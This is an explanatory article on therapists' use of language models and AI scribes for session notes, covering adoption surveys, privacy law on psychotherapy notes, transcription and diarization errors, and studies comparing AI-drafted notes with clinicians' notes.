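# How therapists use language models for notes, treatment planning and session support

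## Therapy records and how many clinicians now use AI

Psychotherapists and psychiatrists use large language models, the type of AI behind ChatGPT, to draft session notes, plan treatment and review their own technique. A few also get suggestions from a model during sessions. In each case a licensed clinician treats the client and signs the record, unlike with the chatbots that some people use instead of a therapist. Much of this work draws on the client's file or adds to it.

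### What a therapist writes, and for whom

At the first appointment, the therapist begins an intake assessment, which records why the client has come, their history of symptoms and treatment, and any risk of suicide or violence. If an insurer is paying, it usually includes a diagnosis too. The treatment plan builds on this assessment and sets out the goals, the method of therapy, how often the two will meet and how they will judge progress. After each session, the therapist writes a progress note. Details vary by country, employer and insurer.

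Many clinicians write progress notes in the SOAP format, which stands for Subjective, Objective, Assessment and Plan. For a client with panic attacks, the therapist might write that she had two attacks this week and avoided the train (Subjective), that she spoke quickly and scored 14 on an anxiety questionnaire (Objective), that avoidance is keeping the panic going (Assessment), and that she will ride one stop with a friend before the next session (Plan). Small errors matter in these notes. If a draft changes "avoided the train" to "took the train", the next reader will wrongly think she has made progress.

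A colleague who takes over the case or prescribes medication may read a therapist's progress notes. Insurers and auditors read them to check that billed sessions took place and were needed. A court can order a therapist to produce them, and clients can usually ask to see their own.

US privacy law also recognizes a more private document, the psychotherapy note. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) defines it as a mental health professional's record or analysis of what people said in a counseling session, and it counts as one only if the professional keeps it apart from the rest of the file. The Military Health System's *Psychotherapy Notes* (2019) lists what the definition excludes: medication, session times, the type and frequency of treatment, test results, and any summary of diagnosis, symptoms, treatment plan, prognosis or progress. These belong in the ordinary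 record. UTMB's *Psychotherapy Notes Policy Term Definition*, from a Texas medical university, describes psychotherapy notes as impressions and details of conversation that are unsuited to the medical record and that the therapist uses in later sessions.

Insurers may review the ordinary record in a payment audit but not the psychotherapy notes, according to the American Psychiatric Association's *Psychotherapy Notes under HIPAA* (2014), and Medicare cannot refuse a claim because a therapist withholds those notes. A psychiatrist who has mixed the two must black out the private material before sending the rest. Clients also have no right under HIPAA to see psychotherapy notes, according to *Psychotherapy Notes Require Extra Privacy Protection*, an AAPC article for medical billing staff. Progress notes do not get this special treatment. *Does HIPAA provide extra protections for mental health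 information*, a page from the US health department (HHS), states that the privacy rule generally treats all health information alike.

An AI tool that works from a whole session takes in both kinds of material at once. A therapist writing by hand sorts the material as she goes and leaves out much of what the client said. If she starts from an AI draft, she has to sort by deleting. Where a sentence ends up can affect who obtains it in a legal dispute.

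### How a language model produces a note

A language model is a program that continues text. Developers train it on very large collections of writing by having it repeatedly predict the next word or piece of a word and adjusting its internal numbers to make the right continuation more likely. Further training makes it follow instructions. To write a progress note, the model processes the instructions and whatever the clinician supplies, such as a transcript or three typed lines, computes how probable each possible next piece of text is, selects one, adds it and repeats. This basic procedure does not check the finished sentence against what happened in the session. A good transcript makes the output much more likely to match the session, but common patterns in clinical writing also influence it. Progress notes very often state that the client denied thoughts of suicide, so a model can produce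 that sentence after a session in which nobody raised the subject, in the same assured clinical tone as the true sentences around it. Many papers and most surveys call such a fabrication a hallucination, which Petrova (2025), in *Survey reveals rapid adoption of AI tools in mental health care*, explains as the tendency of these models to present false information confidently as fact.

Clinicians use language models through three kinds of product. The most familiar is the general chatbot, where the clinician decides what to type in and copies out what is useful. *Identity Threat as a Barrier to NHS Psychology Professionals’ Adoption*, a study of psychology staff in Britain's health service, gives ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude as examples. The second is the AI scribe, such as Heidi Health, which records or receives the session, transcribes it and has a model draft the note. The third is drafting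 built into software the therapist already uses. Talkspace, a US online therapy company, added a feature named Smart Notes to its platform, which its staff describe in *AI-Powered Documentation for Mental Health Providers* (McCrudden, Swirbul and colleagues, 2026).

AI features built into record systems are hard to count because a therapist who clicks "summarize" may not think of it as using AI. Blease, Hagström and colleagues (2026) deliberately left these features out of their questionnaire for *Generative AI Adoption in Psychotherapy Practice Among Mental Health Professionals*, asking only about purposeful use.

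### How many clinicians use AI

The most carefully sampled count comes from a September 2025 survey by the American Psychological Association, the largest US organization of psychologists. Petrova reports that the association compiled a list of more than 126,000 licensed psychologists from state boards and invited 30,000 of them at random. Of the 1,742 who completed the survey, 56% had used AI tools at work in the past year, compared with 29% in 2024. Becker's Behavioral Health's *38% of psychologists fear job loss from AI* reports that only 29% used them at least monthly, up from 11%, and 8% used them daily.

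Psychologists were invited at random, so with 1,742 answers, chance alone would move the 56% by little more than two points either way. But only 6.6% responded, and nobody knows how the other 93% would have answered. If psychologists who use AI were twice as likely to reply as those who don't, the true share of users would be 39%. If non-users were twice as likely to reply, it would be 72%. Petrova calls the response rate typical for this type of survey, which may well be true, but a low rate is harmless only if the people who answer resemble those who don't.

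There are still reasons to take the figure seriously. The questionnaire also covered waiting lists, insurance and stress, so interest in AI was unlikely to be the main reason people filled it in. The rise since 2024 is better supported than the 2025 figure itself. The association had changed how it handled ineligible people, and the 2025 sample had the survey's highest share yet of early-career psychologists. But Petrova describes the shift toward younger respondents as slight, so it would not explain why the percentage nearly doubled.

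Surveys with weaker sampling give similar figures. In October 2025 the National Register of Health Service Psychologists, a US credentialing organization, surveyed 528 people, mostly licensed psychologists, with an average age of 55. Its *Artificial Intelligence in Psychological Practice* reports that 56.9% had used AI for work in the previous six months, but doesn't give the number of people invited. Blease and colleagues recruited 766 therapists in 30 countries between January and March 2026, through professional associations, mailing lists and colleagues who passed the link on. More than half practiced in Germany. Of all respondents, 54.6% had used generative AI in their psychotherapy practice at some point. In a survey by It's Complicated, a therapist platform in Berlin, 51.2% of therapists reported experimenting with AI, according to heise online's *AI in psychotherapy*.

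The four results all fall between 51% and 57%, but they are not directly comparable because the questions differed. A therapist who tried ChatGPT once in 2023 and gave it up would count as a user in Blease and colleagues' survey but not in the National Register's. All four results also come from people who chose to respond, and Blease and colleagues warn that their recruitment may have attracted clinicians interested in AI.

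In *Generative AI Adoption Among Swedish Psychologists and Psychology Master’s Students*, Vernmark and Andersson (2026) worked with the Swedish Psychological Association to survey 1,077 people in January and February 2026. Of these, 30.5% used generative AI professionally daily or weekly, while more than a third had never used it in their work. The most common use was looking things up and checking facts.

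The American Psychiatric Association surveyed more than 2,000 practicing members in the United States and Canada in January 2026. Its April press release, *Survey of APA Members Reveals Optimism, Concern About Use of AI* (2026), reported that 26% used AI for clinical notes and 16% for administrative tasks, and that most psychiatrists did not use AI. In June the association corrected its results page, *How AI is Being Used in Psychiatry* (2026), which now reports 20% for notes, 12% for administrative tasks and 40% who have not used AI in their practice. Its infographic, *AI in Psychiatric Practice* (2026), gives the same corrected figures.

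Even after the correction, the results page still says that most psychiatrists do not use AI, although only 40% have not used it. As many as 60% have therefore used it, but notes and administration account for at most 32 percentage points of that. The rest may use AI for purposes that the highlights leave out, or may have been unsure. For notes, 20% is the figure to use, because the association has replaced its earlier figure of 26%.

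The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), a survey of US physicians from the same weeks, reports in its summary that over 80% currently use AI. That figure, 81%, includes 72% who picked at least one item from a list of 17 uses and 9% who were uncertain which AI uses their practice offered. The real adoption figure is 72%, though the list probably brought more uses to mind than a single yes-or-no question would have.

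These counts include little data on counselors. The American Counseling Association's *New Survey Reveals Professional Counselors Concerns About Consumers Use of AI* (2026) reports what more than 770 counselors think about the public using chatbots, but not how many counselors use AI themselves. Only 53 of the therapists in Blease and colleagues' sample were counselors.

### What they use it for

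A psychologist counts as an AI user whether they have ChatGPT tidy an email or draft the record of a session. Cami Winkelspecht, a child psychologist in Delaware, uses AI for work closer to tidying email. In Michigan Public's *Psychologists are increasingly using — and worrying about — AI tools, poll finds*, she says she makes templates for letters to schools and pediatricians but still writes and edits each letter.

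Among the AI users in the American Psychological Association's survey, 52% used it to help write emails and other materials, 33% to generate content and 32% to summarize notes or articles, which the questionnaire combined in one item. Becker's Behavioral Health reports that 22% used AI for dictation, while heise online describes the same use as note-taking. Only 8% used it to support a diagnosis, and 5% used a chatbot to assist patients directly.

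These percentages count only psychologists who use AI. As a share of everyone surveyed, 22% of 56% is about 12%, or one psychologist in eight. The same calculation gives somewhat higher figures for notes in the other surveys. By early 2026, roughly one therapist in eight to one in five had used AI to write notes, well below the headline adoption rates.

| Source | Respondents | Any AI use at work | AI used for notes, as a share of all respondents |
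|---|---|---|---|
| Petrova and heise online | 1,742 US psychologists, September 2025 | 56%, past year | about 12% |
| National Register of Health Service Psychologists | 528 US respondents, mostly psychologists, October 2025 | 57%, past six months | about 18% |
| American Psychiatric Association | Over 2,000 US and Canadian psychiatrists, January 2026 | 40% had not used it | 20% |
| Blease and colleagues | 766 therapists in 30 countries, January to March 2026 | 55%, ever | about 17% |
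| American Medical Association | 1,692 US physicians, January 2026 | 72%, current | 28%, including charts and billing codes |

Therapists in Blease and colleagues' survey reported more clinical uses than the American psychologists did. The 418 who used AI did so most often for treatment planning (41.9%), followed by administrative tasks (41.4%) and educational material for clients (39.7%). About a third used it to reflect on their own practice or for supervision, and 30.6% used it for session notes. Blease and colleagues did not ask whether anyone checked the AI's answers or what treatment planning involved, so that category could include anything from a request for a worksheet idea to a full case description with a request for a plan.

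The tools were mostly general chatbots. ChatGPT had 354 users among the 418, and Heidi Health had 8. Since 128 people used AI for session notes, many of those notes were probably written with a general chatbot.

In the National Register's survey, 93 of the 294 AI users wrote session or progress notes with it. Only 39 reported entering protected health information, which the survey illustrated with names, diagnoses and notes, and about 7 were unsure. At least 47 people therefore had AI write notes about clients while reporting that they gave it no client information. Some may have typed summaries without identifying details or asked for a blank template. Others may have understood the term more narrowly than the survey did, or been unwilling to admit what they entered, which is a common problem with self-reports, especially when an honest answer is embarrassing.

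The survey figures also rely on memory. The same 294 users estimated that AI saved them an average of 3.89 hours a week, but the median was 2.00 hours. Estimates varied widely (standard deviation 4.81 hours), and a minority of very high ones pulled the average up. The National Register's summary is that early adopters gain close to half a day a week, which is near the average but about twice the median. Nobody timed the work, and the estimates cover emails and presentations as well as notes, so they don't measure the time saved on documentation. In Blease and colleagues' survey, 82.8% of users felt that AI had reduced their workload, but the researchers think selective participation may have raised that share.

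### What worries them

Psychologists' concerns about AI have grown along with their use of it. In the American Psychological Association's 2025 survey, 92% of psychologists had some concern about AI in their field. The most common concern was data breaches (67%, up from 59% a year earlier), followed by unforeseen harm to society (64%) and bias (63%). Concern about hallucinations rose from 44% to 60%, and concern that AI would take over parts of the job rose from 27% to 38%. heise online concludes that psychologists see the risks more clearly as they get to know the tools. That is plausible, but the 2025 survey used a new sample and press coverage of AI grew over the same year, so the totals don't show whether familiarity caused the increase.

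Non-users give similar reasons for avoiding AI. Among 223 people in the National Register's survey who had not used AI in six months, 71.3% cited ethical concerns, 70.0% client privacy and 69.1% accuracy. About half were uncertain about the law.

In that survey, some 49% of respondents agreed that using AI to plan treatment was ethical, but only 38% agreed for session notes, and 44% disagreed. This runs counter to the common assumption that clinicians accept AI for paperwork and resist it for clinical thinking. Written comments from 354 of the therapists in the international survey appear at first to contradict the first survey's result. In *Generative artificial intelligence in psychotherapy*, Blease, Hagström and colleagues (2026) found that documentation was the most widely accepted use, and several commenters valued being able to attend to the client instead of a notepad. But many also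 considered recording a session a far more serious step than using AI on anonymous material, and several had limited or given up AI scribes over data protection.

The most likely explanation for the two results is that therapists object more to handing over what a client said than to having a machine do clerical work. A therapist can ask a chatbot how to treat panic disorder without revealing anything about the client, but an AI scribe needs the whole conversation to write a note about the session.

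## From session recording to draft note

An AI scribe turns a conversation into a note in stages. A microphone records the session, speech recognition software transcribes it, and another program marks who was speaking. Many systems then remove names before a language model condenses the text and fills in a note template. Products vary the order, and some merge stages. Each stage works mainly from the previous one's output, so a transcription error can carry through to the draft.

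### Recording the session

For *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe*, Cresswell, Rose and colleagues (2026) observed clinicians using ambient scribes in English general practices and hospital clinics. The clinicians usually greeted the patient, asked for consent and switched on the recording, keeping a phone or computer close enough to pick up the conversation. They then talked with the patient, mostly without typing. A therapist's routine would probably be similar.

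This stage produces an audio file, often with both voices on one track. The microphone setup affects how accurately the file is transcribed. In *Accuracy of large language model transcription of simulated physician-patient verbal interactions*, Nolan and Burke (2026) started with 12 practice visits between medical students and actors, recorded by a ceiling microphone. They then had people re-enact six of the visits in a quiet room, two to four feet from a microphone. The new transcripts had fewer errors but still had some, even though the re-enactors never talked over each other.

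### Turning speech into text

Speech recognition software turns the audio file into a transcript. Much of the research on therapy uses Whisper, a free model from OpenAI. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, reports about 4.6 million monthly downloads of Whisper's large-v3 version and describes it as still the default, although some newer models are more accurate in the languages they cover.

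To measure accuracy, researchers line up the software's transcript with a careful human one. They count wrong words (substitutions), missing words (deletions) and added words (insertions), and calculate the word error rate:

Word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) ÷ number of words spoken

Suppose a client tells her psychiatrist, "I have not stopped taking the lithium you prescribed me," and the software writes "now" instead of "not". The transcript wrongly records that she has stopped taking the drug. With one error in ten words, its word error rate is 10%. Dropping "the" and "me" instead would have misled nobody, but it would have given a worse rate of 20%, because the measure counts every word equally.

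Nolan and Burke found that Google's NotebookLM got 3.3% of the words wrong or left them out, and added another 0.4%. That is a good result, but they also counted changes of meaning separately, and an average visit of about 2,200 words had 19 errors that changed the meaning of a word or phrase, 8 of them involving medical terms. The software got 7.2% of the words wrong for the actors playing patients, compared with 1.9% for the students. The actors spoke only a quarter of the words, so the overall rate mostly reflected the students. A therapy transcript could likewise have a low overall error rate but a much higher one for the client.

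Published error rates for speech recognition are higher in mental health care than in general dictation. *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition*, a review, gives rates of 7.4% for general dictation and about 25% in mental health settings. In *Development and validation of large language model rating scales*, Eberhardt, Vehlen and colleagues (2025) compared Whisper-based transcripts of 342 real German therapy sessions with human transcripts and found an average error rate of 26.76%. Professional human transcribers have an error rate of about 6%, according to *For the record*, a review of scribes in dentistry and wider healthcare.

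That last figure is not directly comparable with the others. Eberhardt and colleagues calculated an error rate for each sentence and then averaged the rates, so a one-word answer such as "Yes", if transcribed wrongly, counts as 100% and weighs as much as a long sentence without mistakes. They also compared the client's and therapist's lines separately, so a correctly transcribed sentence assigned to the wrong speaker could count as an error. They concluded that the transcripts preserved the core content, because a measure of similarity in meaning averaged 0.90 out of 1. This is reassuring for rating how engaged clients were, which was their purpose, but it is weaker evidence for notes, since "have not stopped" and "have now stopped" can score as very similar. Error rates also vary with accent and dialect.

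Silence causes a different kind of error. Whisper writes its text with a language model guided by the sound, and when the recording contains little speech, that model tends to produce likely text anyway. Zolkepli ran Whisper large-v3 on 42 clips of background room noise, and it wrote words for 61.9% of them. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), three newer recognizers wrote text for 25% to 29% of files that contained only noise.

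Such errors are much rarer in recordings of people talking. Zolkepli cites a 2024 study in which Koenecke and colleagues used Whisper to transcribe more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a collection of recordings for research on a language disorder. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said, and the rate was higher for speakers with longer pauses. Therapy sessions can also have long pauses, but none of these tests used recordings of therapy.

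Developers often deal with silence by adding a voice activity detector, a small program that passes on only the sound it classifies as speech. The detector can also remove quiet speech. In *Beyond Word Error Rate*, Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026) tested Whisper on whispered dictation. Its word error rate rose from 10.1% to 51.4% when a detector filtered the audio.

Two commercial systems in the same tests, Zoom Scribe and OpenAI's GPT-Live-Transcribe, had nearly identical error rates for normal speech in a quiet room, 7.4% and 7.3%. For whispered speech the rates were 34.7% and 8.8%, mostly because Zoom's system left words out. These figures come from one person reading aloud, but systems also differed widely on recordings of 107 speakers, where four left out 7% to 31% of whispered words and six left out under 2%. Few clients whisper for a whole session, but some lower their voice when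 they reach the subject they find hardest to discuss, and a scribe that is accurate for the rest of the hour could miss what they say then.

### Working out who spoke

Next, software divides the recording by speaker, a process called diarization. It groups stretches of speech with similar voices, and a rule or a language model then identifies which group is the therapist's. Each turn in the transcript is labeled with its speaker. Mistakes can matter a lot in therapy, because therapists often put a client's feelings into words. If a therapist says, "So it feels as if nothing will ever change," and the software assigns the line to the client, the note may describe the client as hopeless.

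*Role-guided Speaker Deletion Verification in Clinical Psychiatry Speech Recordings* (Colonel, Katzman and colleagues, 2026) explains why psychiatric conversations are difficult to label by speaker. Short responses such as "mmhmm" overlap with the other person's speech, the two people may take on each other's tone, and a patient's voice changes with emotion and symptoms. The researchers used standard tools to silence one speaker in 48 real psychiatry and therapy recordings. Some of the targeted speaker's words remained in 39 recordings when the target was the clinician and in 43 when it was the patient. The amounts were small, averaging 23 seconds for clinicians and 33 seconds for patients in recordings of almost 42 minutes, though the count left out responses like "mmhmm".

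Standard tools did much worse on real Chinese depression interviews in *DiaWhisper-DPO* (Li, Barata and colleagues, 2026). Three systems labeled only 48% to 51% of turns correctly, while the researchers' own model, which transcribes and labels at the same time, reached 76%. Errors look more common when counted by turns than by seconds, because a one-word answer counts as much as a long story. Software had also altered the voices to protect privacy, which probably made them harder to tell apart. In Nolan and Burke's simulated visits, with unaltered voices, 7.3% of turns had an error.

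A little human help makes it easier to tell the speakers apart. For the German therapy sessions, Eberhardt and colleagues had assistants note who spoke first and pick out at least ten seconds of each person's voice for the software to match.

### Removing names

Some systems then replace names and other personal details with placeholders before processing the text further. *Scaling Therapy Supervision* (2026) describes a cautious research setup in which Whisper transcribed the recordings on the researchers' own machines and Presidio, a Microsoft tool, removed identifying details from the transcripts.

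A program that removes names from text can run only after the speech has been transcribed. If the speech recognition runs on a company's servers, that company receives the client's voice and every name spoken before any names are removed. Gülegen, Haaf and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated documentation of psychiatric interviews*, tested such a system at the Charité hospital in Berlin. It used OpenAI's web service for Whisper to transcribe the speech, and their diagram shows names being removed afterwards.

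Clients can also be recognizable without their names. If a transcript shows that a client is the only vet in a small town and that her brother died in a well-known accident, anyone who lives there can identify her. *Local Language Models for Context-Aware Adaptive Anonymization of Sensitive Text* (2026) lists six groups of identifying details, including people's behavior and experiences, their organizations and hidden data in files. For *Anonpsy* (2026), psychiatrists compared disguised case histories with the originals, and one described a language model's version as "more of a paraphrase".

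Removing details can also damage the note. If every name is replaced with the same placeholder, the next program may not be able to distinguish the client's brother from her boss.

### Condensing the transcript and filling the template

The language model must then reduce the long transcript to about a page. The Charité system cut each transcript into segments of about five minutes. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, summarized each segment with instructions to keep what was medically relevant, and the system linked the summaries in order.

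Splitting a transcript gets around limits on how much text a model can process at once, but it can separate statements that belong together. Suppose a client says early on that she has stopped drinking, then mentions half an hour later that she had wine last night. The summary of each segment could be accurate, but the combined summary could still keep only the first statement. Many newer models can process a whole session at once, though this doesn't always work better. When Colonel and colleagues had four models search transcripts for leftover speech, all four did better with shorter sections than with the full text. Searching is a different task from writing a note, so this is only weak evidence about how models would perform on notes.

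Condensing also requires judging what matters. *Scaling Therapy Supervision* removed fillers such as "um" and short therapist replies such as "Okay" before analyzing sessions. This makes the text cleaner but removes signs of hesitation and of how the therapist responded.

The model then fills the fields of a template, such as medication, family history or mood. It may put information in the wrong field, or write something plausible in a field the conversation never covered. Cresswell and colleagues found that many clinicians had to cut unneeded detail from drafts and add medication doses or parts of the patient's history. For the scribe built into the record system, the supplier had to test and approve even small changes to a template.

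The clinician receives the draft note, checks and corrects it, and saves it or pastes it into the file.

### The Charité study

Gülegen and colleagues measured how much information remained after all these stages. They recorded six simulated interviews in German, modeled on admissions to a psychiatric ward. Psychiatric nurses, residents and volunteers from outside medicine played the patients, and the interviewers didn't know what diagnosis to expect. The smartphone app QUIXXS used Whisper and GPT-4 to produce one report of each interview, and the interviewer wrote another. Amnexis, which develops the app, paid for the study and employed one of its four authors.

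The researchers broke the reports down into 209 yes-or-no items, such as whether the patient used cocaine, and checked each item against the recording. A second rater repeated the work, and the two agreed on 96% of the ratings.

The average word error rate was 9.44%, or about 250 errors in an interview of average length. The researchers calculated this rate after deleting fillers such as "uhm" and correcting non-native speakers' grammar in the transcripts they compared.

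Accuracy, the share of the 209 items that a report got right, was 0.94 for the human reports and 0.78 for the AI reports. The AI's score is less impressive than it looks because most items don't apply to any one patient, and a report gets those right by leaving them out. The study's averages imply that only about 60 items applied in a typical interview, so a blank report would have been right about the other 150 or so, for an accuracy of roughly 0.71.

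The researchers therefore also calculated F1, which gives no credit for correct blanks. It combines two other measures:

- Precision is the share of the items in the report that the recording supports.
- Recall is the share of the items in the recording that the report includes.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is low if either part is low, so a report can't score well by listing everything or by listing only one safe fact. The human reports averaged 0.89 and the AI reports 0.55.

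On average, the AI reports left out 33.5 items and included 13.2 that the recording didn't support. The human reports left out 6.3 and included 7.0 unsupported ones. By a rough calculation from these averages, the AI reports captured fewer than half of the 60 or so items that applied, and about two-thirds of what they included was correct. Omission was the clearer weakness; with only six interviews, the difference in unsupported items could be due to chance.

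The AI did best on plain facts and much worse on psychopathology, the description of a patient's mood, thinking, perception and behavior.

| Part of the report | F1, human reports | F1, AI reports |
|---|---|---|
| Family history | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Medical history | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Medication | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| Current complaints | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Social history | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Psychiatric history | 0.96 | 0.58 |
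| Psychopathology | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| Vegetative symptoms, such as sleep and appetite | 0.56 | 0.45 |

Some of the errors began in the transcript, as examples in *AI-generated documentation of psychiatric interviews* show. One interviewer asked a patient to spell "radio" backward to test his concentration. He correctly answered "O I D A R", but the transcript had only "O I D", which made it look as if he had failed. Another patient said her relationship had ended five or six months earlier. The transcript had "years" instead of "months", so the report lost the link between the breakup and the start of her depression.

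The AI report on the first interview listed several errors in backward spelling, although the interviewer had recorded a perfect score. That patient had failed a different concentration test, serial subtraction, so the report was still right that his concentration was poor. In the second interview, the patient got full marks on both tests, but the AI report listed problems with both.

Other errors arose despite a correct transcript. One AI report stated that a patient took mirtazapine for sleep problems, but his psychiatrist had prescribed it for depression after another drug upset his stomach. The report also listed hallucinations, mistrust and obsessive thoughts, which the researchers marked as errors. It listed suicidality as present, although the interviewer had recorded passive wishes to be dead but no suicidal thoughts or plans. A clinician who signed that draft without reading it would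 have put a false account of the patient's risk on file.

The human reports had errors too. In the report on the second interview, the interviewer wrote that the patient had remembered all three words in a memory test, but she hadn't. The AI report got this right.

Six acted interviews are too few to give a reliable error rate, and the researchers expect that the system would do worse with real patients. But GPT-4 is now an old model, and newer ones would probably summarize better. The study also scored drafts that no clinician had corrected. Its scores are therefore a poor guide to today's scribes, but some of the errors it found would remain with a newer language model, which still couldn't tell from "O I D" alone that the patient also said "A R".

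### What a transcript leaves out

Suppose a therapist asks a client how things are at home. The client looks at the floor, says nothing for ten seconds, and then answers "Fine" in a flat voice. The transcript includes the word "Fine" but leaves out the client's gaze, the pause and the tone of voice.

Psychiatry has no laboratory test or scan that can confirm a disorder, as Bandara, Gunaratna and colleagues note in *Toward Zero-Egress Psychiatric AI* (2026), so clinicians rely on interviews, patients' own accounts and what they observe. A transcript keeps the words but loses most of the observation. A family doctor treating a chest infection loses less, because temperature, chest sounds and test results provide much of the information. In the Charité study, AI reports described two patients' movements as slowed, although the interviewers had found them normal. The software had only text, and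 Gülegen and colleagues describe such entries as guesses.

Transcripts can also omit some of what is audible. *Can We Trust LLMs for Mental Health Screening?* (2026) notes that Whisper's errors on recordings of older people were mainly deletions, especially of hesitations and broken-off speech. *Predicting Psychological Well-Being from Spontaneous Speech using LLMs* (2026) used human transcripts, partly because errors in automatic speech recognition can distort hesitations and emotional expressions. These details can have clinical value. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) combines the timing of pauses with the coherence of what people say to assess thought disorder, a disturbance in how someone's thoughts connect. Software can keep the timing of each word, but a plain transcript doesn't show it.

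Clinicians can fill some of the gaps by describing aloud what they see. One family doctor told Cresswell and colleagues about speaking "as if there was a ghost in the room" and becoming more robotic. Some clinicians in that study thought explaining their reasoning aloud was good practice, while others found it disruptive.

In therapy, saying an observation aloud is part of the treatment. "You've gone quiet" may be the right thing to say, or the therapist may have good reason to wait. If she says it so that the recording captures it, using the scribe has changed the session. It is safer to add the observation to the draft afterward, but she then has to remember it and notice that it is missing.

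### Other ways to produce a draft

A therapist can avoid recording the client by dictating a summary after the session. The software then has only one speaker to transcribe, and she can describe the client's posture and tone and leave out private details that don't belong in the file. QUIXXS can work this way too. A hospital clinician in Cresswell and colleagues' study described dictation as a way to think through the facts and turn them into a narrative, work that a scribe would do for the clinician. But dictation relies on memory, so the summary can't include what the therapist has forgotten, and she has no recording to check it against.

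Therapy by typed message, which Talkspace offers, needs no speech recognition, and the platform records who wrote each message. The model can still omit or invent details when it summarizes the exchange. These notes also lack tone of voice and posture, which the therapist can't hear or see in a typed exchange.

Some developers skip the transcript and have a model write the note directly from the audio. *JYVA at BeTraC* (Dkhissi, Vielzeuf and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model that does this for doctor-patient conversations. Its F1 for medical concepts was 0.50 on the main test, compared with 0.54 for the best system in the competition. Automated checks found an unsupported claim, an unsupported number or runaway repetition in 7.5% of its notes.

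A tidy note can still mislead. In their earlier trials, when they added rules against repetition and overlong output to a basic version, the share of notes with a valid SOAP structure rose from 47% to 98.5%, but the share with at least one of the problems above also rose, from 26.5% to 60.5%, mainly because of unsupported numbers. A clinician using such a system also has no transcript to check the note against, unless separate software makes one.

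Therapists who don't want a client's words to reach an outside company can run the models on their own equipment. This usually means using a smaller model and compressing it by storing its internal numbers, called parameters, less precisely. Bandara and colleagues say that a model with 3 billion parameters, stored at four bits each, needs 1.5 to 2 gigabytes of memory, and that typical mid-range and flagship phones have 6 to 12. They cite tests in which phones produced 5 to 15 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second. At that speed, a 400-word note would take roughly half a minute to two minutes, plus the time to process the transcript.

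Their own phone app suggests psychiatric diagnoses and doesn't write notes. They report that it was about as accurate as their earlier server version, but this doesn't show how well a phone would summarize a 50-minute session. Eberhardt and colleagues came closer to a scribe's workload by transcribing full therapy sessions on local machines and analyzing them with Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, on a computer with 64 gigabytes of memory. They used the model to rate clients' engagement, though, and didn't test how well it writes notes. Local processing keeps the session away from outside servers, but the therapist has to protect or delete any recording or transcript she saves on her own device.

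## What finished notes leave out and invent

The Charité study tested reports of psychiatric admission interviews. The most detailed comparison of AI and therapist notes for psychotherapy is *TN-Eval* (Shah, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which Shah worked on as an intern at Amazon. The AI notes covered more of what a note should contain than therapists' notes did, but they also included more invented information. Therapists who rated both kinds preferred the AI notes.

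### Notes on fifty counseling conversations

Therapists have no standard checklist for a good note, so the researchers built one with about two dozen items. A therapist with more than 20 years of experience helped them list what belongs in each part of a SOAP note, and four others checked the list. For example, the Subjective section should include the client's symptoms and reason for coming, and the Plan should include what the therapist will do next and when the two will meet.

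The conversations came from AnnoMI, a public collection of counseling dialogues. Thirteen therapists wrote notes on 50 of them, and so did several language models. Nine other licensed therapists then rated the therapists' notes and those of two 2024 models, Llama 3.1 70B from Meta and Mistral Large 2 from the French company Mistral. Each note got two independent ratings on three measures:

- Completeness is the share of rubric items that the note covers. Raters judged this from the note alone, so an item counted as missing even if the subject never came up in the conversation.
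- Conciseness is the share of sentences that serve at least one rubric item.
- Faithfulness is the share of sentences that the conversation supports. Raters had to find the supporting passage for each sentence, or mark the sentence as a misinterpretation or as having come from nowhere.

The raters also gave each note ordinary marks from 1 to 5 for the same qualities and for how acceptable it was overall.

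| Measure | Therapists | Llama 3.1 70B | Mistral Large 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 29.5% | 39.7% | 38.1% |
| Conciseness | 75.6% | 84.0% | 91.5% |
| Faithfulness, checked by sentence | 87.0% | 68.5% | 71.8% |
| – Subjective | 92.0% | 95.0% | 97.9% |
| – Objective | 85.1% | 49.0% | 60.4% |
| – Assessment | 85.4% | 80.9% | 84.8% |
| – Plan | 78.2% | 46.6% | 43.8% |
| Faithfulness, marked out of 5 | 4.43 | 4.68 | 4.90 |
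| Overall acceptance, marked out of 5 | 2.34 | 3.34 | 3.73 |

A short talk about smoking may involve no homework, questionnaire or medication, and each absence lowers the completeness score. The therapists' score of 29.5% therefore doesn't mean that they left out 70% of what mattered. Comparing the writers' scores with each other is fairer, because they all worked from the same conversations.

Even so, invented details could raise a note's completeness score. A note got credit for "mental status" if it described the client's appearance, speech or thinking, whether or not the description was true. This item was covered in 22% of therapists' notes, 73% of Llama's and 88% of Mistral's, but many of the models' sentences in that part of the note had no support. When reporting what the client had said, the models were as faithful as the therapists, or slightly more so.

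The instructions were partly responsible. They required the client's appearance, mood and speech patterns, which a transcript mostly doesn't show, and both short-term and long-term goals, which the therapist and client may never have discussed. A model following these instructions had to invent the missing details. The therapists often wrote a single sentence about the next session, and their Plans averaged 29 words, compared with about 75 for the two models. Shah and colleagues used one simple prompt for every model and expect a better one to improve the notes.

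The AI notes covered more than the therapists' notes, but they named the method or technique the therapist used in only 1% to 2% of cases. The therapists' notes named it in 12%, which is also low. Therapists seldom announce a technique as they use it, so the model has to recognize it from the conversation. The omission matters to an insurer that wants to know what treatment it paid for. The rubric also requires every note to show that the therapist considered the client's safety, including any risk of suicide. Shah and colleagues report coverage for each item in the four SOAP sections but not for this requirement.

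The conversations had a median length of 1,067 words, whereas a 50-minute therapy session usually runs to several thousand. A model has to leave out far more of a full session to produce a note of the same length, so omissions would probably be more common. The therapists who wrote the notes also had not led the conversations, and they might have written fuller or more accurate notes about their own clients.

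### The same raters missed the errors

The therapists' notes were clearly the most faithful when the nine raters checked sentences against the transcript, but came last when the same raters gave marks out of 5. The difference was clearest in Mistral's Plans, where only 44% of the sentences had support in the conversation, yet raters gave an average of 4.88 out of 5 for faithfulness.

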